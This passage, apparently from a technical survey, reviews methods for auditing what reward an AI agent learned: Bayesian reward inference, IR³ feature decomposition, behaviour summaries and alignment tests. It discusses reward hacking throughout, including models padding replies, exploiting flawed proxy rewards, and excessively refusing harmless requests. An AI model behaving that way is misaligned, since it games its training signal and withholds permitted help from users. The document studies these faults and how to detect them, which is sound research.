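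$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \text{prior}\big).$$

The first term is high when the weights explain the data $D$, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. The software does this in five rounds, each with a fifth of the data, and uses the result of each round as the prior for the next.

In the main experiment, feedback training used an existing toxicity classifier as the true reward. The pairs were completions of about 20 tokens from before and after training. Bou and colleagues then repeated the process for helpfulness, with an existing helpfulness reward model in place of the classifier:

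| | Toxicity, Llama 1B | Toxicity, Llama 8B | Helpfulness, Llama 1B | Helpfulness, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| F1 for single texts | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| AUROC for single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Calibration error, single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |

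AUROC is the chance that the reward ranks a random good text above a random bad one, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions are right. The larger model helps considerably with toxicity but hardly at all with helpfulness, where the recovered reward judges single texts only moderately well.

The calibration figures may describe adjusted probabilities. For toxicity with the smaller model, Bou and colleagues report an average squared error of 0.053 for pairs. But a pair in the wrong order has a squared error of at least 0.25, so if 24.8% of pairs are in the wrong order, the average must be at least 0.062. Bou and colleagues mention using a standard recalibration step, which might explain the difference. If it does, the small errors don't show that the posterior itself is well calibrated.

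The reward also scores the completion without the prompt. "Yes, go ahead" gets the same score whether someone has asked to open a window or to delete a database. The warehouse version would give the long aisle the same score whether or not a worker was in the short one, so it could only infer "avoid the short aisle".

### Noise, ignorance and planted words

A posterior over rewards lets the auditor separate two sources of uncertainty in a prediction, noise in the choice itself and ignorance about which reward is right. More data can reduce only the ignorance. Entropy measures the total uncertainty, and for a choice between two options it is at most 0.693 nats, when each has a probability of 0.5. Suppose two rewards are equally probable. If both give one option a probability of 0.5, the total is 0.693 and all of it is noise, because both rewards give the same prediction. If one gives 0.9 and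 the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.693. But each reward alone gives an entropy of only 0.325, so the remaining 0.368 is ignorance about which reward is right.

Bou and colleagues tested whether this could expose shortcuts by adding irrelevant words to some of the prompts. They expected a sound reward to become more uncertain about the outputs from those prompts, and a reward that had learned the word as a shortcut to become overconfident. The variance of the reward separated these outputs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. The average reward scored 0.63 to 0.71 and the toxicity classifier 0.55 to 0.58, although an irrelevant word should have little effect on a toxicity classifier.

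The variance mostly measures how unusual a text is. With independent weights, it equals

$$\text{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(o)^2.$$

Since the features average zero over the training texts, this sum grows as a text moves away from the average training text. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a standard measure of distance from the training data, though the formula makes a high correlation almost inevitable. A high variance is therefore a good warning that the reward may not apply to a text. But the yellow light was on in every training run, so a lit light is not unusual and does not raise the variance. To detect the light's influence this way, the auditor would have to suspect it already, add the light to a scene, and notice that the variance does not rise.

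### What a shrinking posterior shows

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the sum of $\log \sigma_i^2$ over all the weights, which they call the log-determinant. This sum fell in every round, which they take as evidence that the data were ruling out rival rewards. They also suggest that a widening posterior would indicate conflicting data.

However, their method can't produce a wider posterior if the fitting runs to completion. At the maximum, the derivative of the objective with respect to each variance is zero, which gives

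$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{i,\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{i,\text{old}}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathbb{E}_q\big[p(1-p)\big]\,(\Delta\phi_i)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward gives to the observed order. Nothing in the sum can be negative, so every round narrows every weight or leaves it unchanged, whatever the data contain. If someone shuffled the pairs by tossing a coin, the posterior would still shrink. It would even shrink faster, because $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

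The approximation also hides the ambiguity that matters most. Suppose the warehouse reward has one weight for passing a worker and one for passing a light, each with a prior variance of 1, and the two always appear together. The pairs contain information only about the sum of the weights. If they add 99 to the right-hand side of the equation for each weight, both variances fall to 0.01, and the difference between the weights appears to have a standard deviation of 0.14. In the exact posterior it is still 1.41, the same as before any data. The auditor would report with confidence that the robot avoids workers and lights equally, although she has learned nothing about how the penalty divides between them. Because this result becomes the next prior, data from a later round with a worker and no light would have to overcome that false confidence.

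For toxicity with the smaller Llama model, Bou and colleagues compared the five rounds with a single round. The log-determinant was −196 after the single round and −897 after five. Accuracy on pairs was about the same, at 76.0% and 75.2%. In exact Bayesian inference, splitting data into rounds doesn't change the final posterior. If the single round used all the data, the difference in log-determinant comes from the approximation or the fitting. If it used a fifth of the data, the difference shows that more data narrow a posterior. In either case, the lower log-determinant wouldn't show that the extra rounds ruled out a wrong explanation.

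The size of the fall is also misleading. This model represents a text with 2,048 numbers, so a total fall of 701 narrows the typical weight's standard deviation by only about 16%. Bou and colleagues read the larger model's log-determinant of −1,285 as a sign that its reward is easier to identify, but that model has twice as many weights. Its log-determinant per weight is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model.

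A shrinking posterior thus shows that data have accumulated under the assumed model. To find out whether the ambiguity is resolved, the auditor should track how the weights depend on one another and check the uncertainty of the difference she cares about. She should also collect pairs for which the rival explanations make different predictions. Bou and colleagues list a version of this as future work, in which uncertainty guides the choice of new data.

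### Training a new model on the inferred reward

The last stage of the Alignment Auditor is to retrain the original model on the inferred reward and compare the result with training on the true reward. When Bou and colleagues did this for toxicity, the rewards from rounds two to five reduced it about as much as the true reward had. With the reward from round one, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And".

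This result is useful because accuracy on pairs does not reveal such fragments. Bou and colleagues conclude that the posterior has to narrow before anyone trains on it. But the training used only the posterior's mean, not its width. By the end of round two, the method had twice as much data as after round one, which could explain why the mean was better.

In a similar test by Joselowitz and colleagues, the smaller Pythia model's rate of toxic replies fell from 12.4% to 6.7% under the true reward and to 6.2% under the inferred one. The larger model's rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.2% under the true reward and to 22.3% under the inferred one, so there was hardly any change to reproduce. In another test, Patel and colleagues reduced toxicity to about 4% with the true reward, 6% with the failure-aware reward and 9% with a standard one.

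Such a test shows that the inferred reward is good enough to produce the measured behavior under similar training. Some inferred rewards fail even this test. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents and their rewards together, then used the finished rewards to train new agents from scratch. In a running task, the longer the original agent practiced between comparisons, the better it became and the worse the new agents did. They suspect that most of the later comparisons were between good runs, so the reward gave beginners little guidance. An auditor who samples only a competent agent also lacks data on poor runs. The test of the language models above was easier because their training started from an already trained model.

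The length of training matters too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a repaired reward for simulated glucose monitoring could train new policies well, but results deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

In the toxicity studies, the researchers knew the true reward, so they chose prompts likely to produce toxic text and measured whether toxicity fell. A simple list of forbidden words might also pass that part of the test. In a real audit, nobody knows which behavior to measure, and there is no training curve from the true reward to compare against. The auditor can still compare the retrained model with the original agent, but she has to do so in situations where the explanations differ. For example, a warehouse robot retrained on "avoid lights" will behave exactly like the original while every bulb works,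 so she has to compare them with a bulb out.

Even a high score under the true reward doesn't guarantee similar behavior. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a method that approximates a reward with a weighted list of plain-language objectives. Models trained on these lists earned over 90% of the score that the original training achieved. But when people picked which of four responses most resembled the originally trained model's, they chose this method's response only 35.6% of the time. They chose the untrained model's response 20.6% of the time.

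Chen and colleagues also studied a GPT-2 helpfulness reward that appears to be the one in the Alignment Auditor's helpfulness test. Their method identified an undesirable objective, such as being more permissive about illegal acts, in 58.8% of 34 trials. An auditor could recover this reward perfectly and still see only a score for helpfulness. *IR³* (2026) therefore recovers a reward network and then decomposes it. An auditor with only outputs can't use Chen and colleagues' method, because it needs the original reward scores, but she can still compare outputs from many checkpoints, as it does. In a small test, the method found misaligned objectives in three of four trials with all the checkpoints and in one of four with only the first and last.

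A fitted reward also does not necessarily act as a general motive. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, inferred from language models' choices which outcomes they preferred, then offered those outcomes as incentives for good essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The writing was no better than when they offered outcomes the models disliked, or nothing. The inferred preferences predicted the models' choices between outcomes but not their effort on another task.

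### Many steps, weekly updates and people who disagree

These studies treat each reply as a single choice. For an agent that acts over many steps, the auditor has to compare whole runs and include the situation in the features. Otherwise she will mistake a step that leads somewhere good for a step that is good in itself. She also has to start both versions in the same conditions, or she will attribute the effect of a worker walking past during one run to a change in the robot. At 70 seconds a run, collecting 20,000 pairs from the warehouse would take about 32 days, and a robot updated weekly would change four times in that period. She would need a simulator, or a reward with only a few features, which takes less data to fit.

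Using each posterior as the next prior assumes that all the data describe one fixed reward. If the robot learns to avoid the short aisle for ten weeks and to prefer it for the next ten, the method will settle on an average near zero and become increasingly certain of it. The auditor can avoid this by widening the distribution before each week's data. Suppose a weight starts with a variance of 1 and each week's data measure it with an error variance of 1. With a fixed reward, the variance falls to 1/21, or about 0.05, after 20 weeks. If she adds 0.5 to the variance each week, it settles at 0.5, so her estimate is less certain but reflects the robot's current reward. She can also fit a separate reward to each update, as with the log-ratios.

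Disagreement between operators causes a different error. Suppose half the teachers who use a grading assistant want detailed comments and the other half want brief ones, and the assistant has learned to give each teacher what she wants. If the auditor fits a reward without including which teacher is asking, longer replies will win about half the time, and the auditor will record the difference as noise. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists Bayesian preference models and mixtures of rewards that depend on context among the responses to this kind of problem. In the simplest version, each teacher gets her own adjustment to a shared set of weights, and the auditor's prompts have to state which teacher is asking.

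If the assistant has instead settled on medium-length comments for everyone, its outputs reflect only that compromise, and analysing them cannot recover what each teacher wanted. If the two groups' corrections shifted its comments in opposite directions in successive weeks, only the version from between the two shifts will show that this happened.

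## Breaking a reconstructed reward into readable features

A reward fitted to an agent's outputs may correctly predict which of two replies the agent will prefer, but a single score doesn't show which features of a reply produced it. IR³, a method that Beigi and colleagues introduced in 2026, breaks the score into parts that a person can try to read. It is meant to find *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a grading assistant may have learned to pad its comments because its scorer gives long ones higher scores. The auditor needs responses from the agent before and after training, and a set of examples in which the fault occurs.

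### Picking out the trained model's response

For each prompt, the software collects one response from the trained model and four from the earlier one. It then trains a reward network to score the trained model's response highest. Beigi and colleagues call this contrastive inverse reinforcement learning. They start from the same formula as the log-ratio, with $\beta$ set to 1, so the probability that the trained model gives response $o$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi(o \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\exp(R(x,o))/Z(x)$.

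Calculating $Z(x)$ directly would mean adding up a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can do this.

Comparing five responses avoids the problem. Call them $o_0$ to $o_4$, in random order. If $o_i$ is the one from the trained model, the probability of drawing these five is

$$\pi(o_i \mid x)\prod_{j \neq i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_j \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(R(x,o_i)\big)}{Z(x)}\prod_{j=0}^{4}\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_j \mid x).$$

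On the right-hand side, only the exponential depends on $i$. Bayes' rule divides this expression by the sum of the same expression over all five candidates, so $Z(x)$ and the product cancel:

$$P(i \mid o_0,\dots,o_4,x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(R(x,o_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{4}\exp\!\big(R(x,o_j)\big)}.$$

Training adjusts the network to raise this probability for the right response. In the warehouse, with the worker and the light present, the long aisle's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.8, so $\exp(R)$ is 4 for the long aisle and 0.25 for the short one. If only one of the five runs took the long aisle, the probability that it came from the updated robot is 4/(4 + 4 × 0.25), or 0.8. With only one earlier response per prompt, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, so the network estimates the same log-ratio as before, again up to a constant for each prompt.

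To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models in turn and tried to recover each reward from the outputs. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the ordinary correlation from 0.86 to 0.91. The best results needed 50,000 contrastive pairs. With 5,000, the rank correlation was 0.79.

They also trained a new model on a recovered reward. Training raised its average true reward from 2.15 to 4.41, about 94% of the improvement needed to match the model under audit, which scored 4.55. But its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model under audit fell only from 0.046 to 0.024, so by that measure about half of the difference in behavior remained.

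### From a score to a scorecard

Just before computing the final score, the reward network represents a response as a list of 2,048 numbers, $h$. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, $R = w \cdot h + b$. This looks like the readable warehouse reward, except that the individual numbers usually have no clear meaning.

IR³ therefore trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites $h$ as a small number of active features chosen from a large dictionary. Each feature $i$ has an activation $f_i$, which is zero for most features in any one response, and a fixed direction $d_i$. The SAE approximates $h$ as $b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant. Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits in the same way:

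$$R \approx C + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i), \qquad C = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b.$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. The training loss penalizes errors in the score as well as in $h$, which keeps the total close to the original score.

The next step is to find features whose contribution is unusually high in the known bad examples. IR³ flags a feature when its z-score reaches two. The z-score is the feature's average contribution in bad replies, minus its average in ordinary replies, divided by its standard deviation in ordinary replies. The scorecard below shows the calculation for a grading assistant, using invented numbers.

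| Feature | Contribution to one reply | Average, ordinary replies | Standard deviation, ordinary replies | Average, bad replies | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to a line of the student's work | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Restates the assignment | 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Adds a general caveat | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Misspells words | 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

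With a constant of 0.1, this reply scores 3.2. Restating the assignment is the only feature that passes the threshold, and it contributes 1.8 of the 3.2. IR³ adds up the contributions of the flagged features to detect other bad replies.

Beigi and colleagues also check whether chance could explain a high average. They draw 1,000 random sets of ordinary examples, each as large as the bad set, and count how often a random set scores as high. They then correct for the number of features tested. The caveat feature would pass easily, because its average moved by 0.3, while chance would typically move it by about 0.014 with 200 bad replies. The auditor should therefore also look at features just below the threshold.

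The check can also pass features unrelated to the fault. Each unrelated feature has about a one in a thousand chance of beating all 1,000 random sets, so about ten would do so in a dictionary of 10,000 such features, and the correction would not remove them. The threshold helps exclude them because chance rarely moves the average of several hundred replies by two standard deviations.

The unknown constant for each prompt can also make an irrelevant feature look important. Suppose most of the bad replies concern history essays. The network can add 3 points to every reply about history without changing which reply it picks for any prompt, but a feature for history would then get a high z-score. The auditor can remove this effect by subtracting the feature's contribution in the earlier model's reply to the same prompt.

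### How well the flagged features detect faults

Beigi and colleagues tested detection on three faults. In the first, they trained a model on a proxy reward that differed from a known true reward. In the second, the model had learned to write long responses, and in the third, it had learned to refuse harmless requests. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling bad responses from good ones.

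| Fault | IR³ | Proxy reward | Simple rule for that fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed proxy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Excessive length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

IR³ flagged 22 features for excessive length. Beigi and colleagues grouped these into wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. IR³ also flagged 19 features for excessive caution, covering refusal templates, hedging and references to safety. An auditor could act on these descriptions more easily than on a single score for length or caution.

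No one appears to have independently replicated IR³ as of October 2026. The April 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the method but mentions no replication. Several studies of SAEs give reasons to be careful with IR³'s results.

IR³ learns from labeled bad examples, while the proxy reward and the simple rules in the table do not. The table lacks an important baseline, an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples, which might do just as well. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, ran this kind of check on 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring pieces of reasoning. They trained an SAE on a language model's activations for these texts and kept the features that best distinguished the two groups. These features separated the groups cleanly, with a silhouette score of 0.79,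 where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. But a plain text classifier also told the groups apart, with an AUROC of 0.75 on new examples. Text length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer were alone enough to reach 0.70. The features mostly distinguished finished answers from unfinished ones and gave little information about the quality of the reasoning. An auditor using IR³ should first train a text classifier on her bad examples to learn how much the features add.

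The feature names also need checking. To name a feature, Beigi and colleagues take the 100 passages from the bad examples that activate it most and ask GPT-4o what they have in common. This leaves out good responses that activate the same feature, so a feature named "refusal template" may also be active when the model properly refuses to help with a crime. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that a sparse decomposition alone doesn't determine which feature stands for which attribute. For length, its method rewrites responses to be longer or shorter and checks whether the feature rises or falls. An auditor could do the same with her grading assistant by removing the restated assignment from a reply and checking that only the expected contribution falls.

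She may also get a different list of features each time she trains the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. In one case with 131,000 features, only 30% appeared under different seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest activations, as IR³'s does, varied more than another common type. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the useful information. The others have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface patterns.

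It would be sensible to train several SAEs and rely on the features that recur. However, a fault taught by a handful of corrections may be a rare surface pattern, such as a phrase that one operator always added. An auditor who discards every unstable feature could therefore miss the fault.

Good detection also doesn't prove that the features are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with part of their weights frozen at random values did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones when a classifier used five features at once. IR³'s detection scores would be more convincing if they were compared with scores from a partly random SAE.

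### Repairing the agent

Once IR³ has flagged some features, the developers can retrain the agent to rely on them less. In the scorecard, removing the flagged contribution lowers the reply's reward from 3.2 to 1.4. Beigi and colleagues try four ways of reducing the agent's reliance on flagged features. Among them, *clean reward optimization* retrains the agent by reinforcement learning on the reward without the flagged contributions, *adversarial shaping* changes the reward to discourage the flagged features, and *constrained optimization* limits how much they may contribute.

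In *distillation*, a simpler method, the agent writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the software picks the one with the best clean reward after a penalty for flagged contributions. If even this response relies too much on the flagged features, the software drops the prompt. The agent then learns to imitate the chosen responses to the remaining prompts. This takes 5 to 10 GPU-hours for a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 to 50 for each of the other methods.

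| Training | Gap between proxy and true reward | Responses both longer and worse than an alternative | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.86 | 42% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Best result from five existing methods | 1.08 | 32% | 56.2% | 14.5% |
| Clean reward optimization | 0.62 | 21% | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial shaping | 0.41 | 16% | 67.2% | 8.2% |
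| Constrained optimization | 0.45 | 15% | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| Distillation | 0.71 | 24% | 71.8% | 11.5% |

All four repair methods beat the existing methods on every measure, and adversarial shaping and constrained optimization did best overall. Beigi and colleagues rank distillation last throughout but report that it had the highest win rate. With adversarial shaping, the true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38 while the proxy reward fell from 5.38 to 4.79, as one would expect if the agent had stopped exploiting the proxy. The repaired models still refused about 90% of harmful requests, and their general capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's.

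Removing one fault can make another worse, though. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with a length penalty. Under the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change, so a routine capability check would have missed the damage.

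Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the fault elsewhere. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward, because the moved fault appears only in new responses from the retrained model. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to certify success.

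Beigi and colleagues measure the outputs of the repaired models, which is better than rescoring old outputs. In the test with a flawed proxy, they also know the true reward and show that it rose. For length and caution, they mostly measure the fault they set out to repair. An auditor who has removed padding from the grading assistant should also check whether its comments have become more confident, more flattering or less accurate.

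### Features that the agent may not have

The features on the scorecard belong to the auditor's reward network, which may represent a situation differently than the agent does. Suppose a shelf hides the worker from the warehouse robot's camera, so the robot has learned to rely on the yellow light. The auditor's network reads the warehouse records, which include every worker's position. Because the worker and the light always appear together, the network can recognize the updated robot's runs equally well from either. Its scorecard might give all the credit to a feature for workers, whom the robot can't see.

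This explanation would predict the robot's choices perfectly until the bulb failed. The auditor can test it by separating the worker from the light, as before. A successful repair would not confirm the explanation, because retraining can change the robot's behavior even if the scorecard is wrong about the cause. She would have to apply an SAE to the agent's own activations to get evidence about what the agent itself computes.

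### Which faults IR³ would catch

IR³ works best on common faults that show up in a single response and are familiar enough for someone to collect 100 to 500 examples. Corrections can teach such faults. If teachers keep asking for more detail, the grading assistant may learn to pad its comments. If operators step in whenever an assistant gives a dangerous answer, it may learn to refuse harmless questions too. Beigi and colleagues tested faults similar to both.

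The yellow light is much harder. Until a bulb fails, there are no bad examples to collect. Even if the auditor suspected a fault and labeled some ordinary runs as bad, the light would also be on in all the other runs, so it wouldn't stand out.

Like the log-ratio, the reconstructed reward covers only what changed between the two versions. If the grading assistant padded its comments as much before the teachers corrected it as it did afterward, the reconstructed reward for padding will be about zero.

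Other faults go unnoticed because nobody considers them faults. If the operator who misjudges distances also picks the bad examples, she won't include runs where the robot stays too far from shelves. Rare faults are difficult because they give the reward network few examples to learn from. A phrase that triggers bad advice in one conversation out of 10,000 would appear about five times in 50,000 comparisons.

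Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing examples limits IR³ to faults that someone has anticipated. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) find features without any examples of the fault. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text, and looked for SAE features that differed strongly and consistently within the pairs. Suppressing ten of these features in six explicit reward models raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on a benchmark's hardest cases, where style and quality conflict. An auditor could feed similar pairs to a reconstructed reward, such as two warehouse scenes that differ only in the light. This would let her test for a fault before it causes an accident, though she would still have to suspect that the light matters.

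Two other studies use SAEs on explicit rewards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds an SAE into the reward model, so that its scores come directly from the features. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to correct a model that scores steps in mathematical reasoning and gives high marks to some illogical solutions. Both suggest that SAE features can help correct a reward, but neither tests whether a reward reconstructed from an agent's behavior has the right features.

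Saved checkpoints may help an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a specific problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that searches outputs from successive checkpoints for a shortcut, then narrows down when the shortcut began. The search succeeded in three cases. Outputs from after the shortcut appeared could serve as IR³'s bad examples, with earlier outputs as a baseline. But these shortcuts mostly left obvious traces in the text's wording or structure. If a grading assistant learned to be slightly more generous to students who argue with it, it might leave no such trace, and someone would have to read the grades closely to notice.

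## Comparing the agent's behaviour before and after an update

An auditor can also show people how the agent behaved before and after an update, instead of examining its reward. A warehouse manager who sees a robot drive at a worker can tell that something is wrong without knowing the robot's reward. But nobody can watch an agent in every situation, so the results depend heavily on which situations the auditor picks.

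### Picking important situations

The obvious method is to watch the agent from the start until time runs out. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compared this with a method that looks for moments when the agent's choice matters. It uses the agent's *Q-values*. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

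$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The software runs the agent in a simulator, calculates how important each state is, and keeps short clips around the most important ones. In the experiments, it ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 steps each.

Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. Their odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were most misleading for the pair with the biggest difference in skill, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early. In a second experiment, with 48 people, a variant that avoids near-duplicate clips helped participants tell the two weakest agents apart. HIGHLIGHTS is still used as a baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words*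 (2025), which studies written summaries.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. For one pair of agents, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't realize what a short summary leaves out.

A bigger problem for an auditor is that a state's importance depends on the agent's own Q-values. Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognize states that people would consider important. Suppose the warehouse robot has learned a penalty of 500 for yellow lights and none for workers. With the light on, it expects −540 from the short aisle and −70 from the long one, so the importance is 470. With a worker in the aisle and the light off, it expects −40 and −70, so the importance is only 30. The clips will show the robot avoiding aisles where the light is on, usually with a worker in them,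 and the manager will conclude that it is careful around people.

### Picking situations where the two versions disagree

An auditor could make one such summary for each version of the agent, but Amitai and Amir (2021) point out in *I Don't Think So* that this can hide differences between the versions. Two good agents may assign high importance to the same states and act the same way in them, so their clips look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere.

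The DISAGREEMENTS method runs both agents in one simulation. One agent, the leader, is in control, and at every step the software checks what the other would do. When the two actions differ, the software saves the state and lets the other agent act from there for a few steps. It then restores that state and continues with the leader. Afterward the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

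There may be far more disagreements than anyone can watch, so the software ranks them. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, and takes the value of a state, $V$, to be the sum of the two agents' highest Q-values there. If the leader ends its clip in state $s_L$ and the other agent in $s_D$, the importance of the disagreement is

$$\lvert V(s_L) - V(s_D) \rvert.$$

For example, if both agents value $s_L$ at 0.9 and $s_D$ at 0.2, the importance is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. The importance is zero if one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place.

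Amitai and Amir tested this with 74 people and three agents that play Frogger, a game where a frog has to cross a road and a river. People who saw the disagreements were significantly better at picking the stronger agent in all three pairs. Some people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

In a second study, 45 people judged which of two simulated cars, trained on different rewards, gave more priority to, say, speed or keeping its distance. The results were mixed. The one significant gain from showing disagreements arose mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show the distance-keeping car only in the bottom lane, where the other car had learned to drive. On another question, people did slightly worse with the disagreements, though that difference could be due to chance. The evidence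 that the method shows which agent is more skillful is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shows what each agent has learned to prioritize. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements in the same way and compares the states that the two agents reach afterward.

Suppose the old warehouse robot always takes the short aisle and the updated one avoids lights. The two versions behave differently whenever the light is on. A clip of an empty, lit aisle would reveal the mistake, because the old robot would drive straight through and the new one would make a detour. But the leader has to see such a clip. If the simulator reproduces ordinary days, the light never comes on without a worker present, and the update will look like a success in every clip.

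The auditor would also miss the most dangerous situation, a worker in the aisle with the light off, because both versions drive in. Like the log-ratio, the method shows only what the update changed. It also misses small changes, because it compares only the versions' preferred actions. If the probability of choosing the short aisle falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the preferred action stays the same, and the auditor would need the log-ratio or perhaps the network's internal activations to notice the change.

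### Testing agreement with a person's values

If a person can express what she wants as a reward function, software can choose the test situations. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares the result to a driving test, with one short list of questions that works for any robot. An auditor could give the same test after every update.

Under one definition, a robot is aligned with a person if every policy that is best under the robot's reward is also best under the person's. Good behavior alone doesn't show that a robot is aligned, because a robot with a constant reward might behave well by chance.

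The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The robot always takes the best action under its own reward, and that reward is a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ list the feature totals to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the person's best policy, with later features discounted. The robot is aligned if its weights $w'$ satisfy

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

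in every state, for every action $a$ that is best under the person's reward and every action $b$ that isn't.

This can be a very long list of conditions, but most of them are usually redundant. Suppose the warehouse has hundreds of aisles, with detours of 10 to 50 seconds. The person would accept any of these detours to avoid a worker and none of them to avoid a light. Four questions about the robot's preferences cover the whole building:

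| Choice | Right answer | What it shows, if each second costs one point |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, dark aisle or a detour | aisle | The robot prefers shorter trips |
| Dark aisle with a worker or a 50-second detour | detour | The penalty for workers is over 50 |
| Empty, lit aisle or a 10-second detour | aisle | The penalty for lights is under 10 |
| Lit aisle with a worker or a 50-second detour | detour | The two penalties add up to over 50 |

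A robot that accepts a 50-second detour to avoid a worker will also accept a 20-second one, so a question about the shorter detour is unnecessary. The last question is necessary because the robot might be attracted to lights. With a penalty of 60 for workers and a bonus of 20 for lights, it would answer the first three questions correctly and still drive at a worker under a lit bulb. Two questions were enough in one of Brown and colleagues' grid worlds, where a robot has to reach a green square without entering the water.

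This test's weak point is that it covers only the features the auditor thinks of. An auditor who never thought of lights would ask only about workers and travel time. If her pictures of workers came from the warehouse's records, the light would be on in all of them, and a robot that avoids only lights would pass.

A policy trained on corrections usually doesn't meet the other requirements either. It has no reward weights to read, it may not always take the best action under any sensible reward, and a robot may have no way of stating a preference between two routes. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment, so an auditor who can only watch the robot act loses the guarantee. More trials reduce the chance of missing a rare mistake but never eliminate it. If she can read the action probabilities in every state, she can check whether the robot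 gives any probability to a wrong action. But most neural networks give every action some probability and would fail this check, so in practice she has to allow some tolerance.

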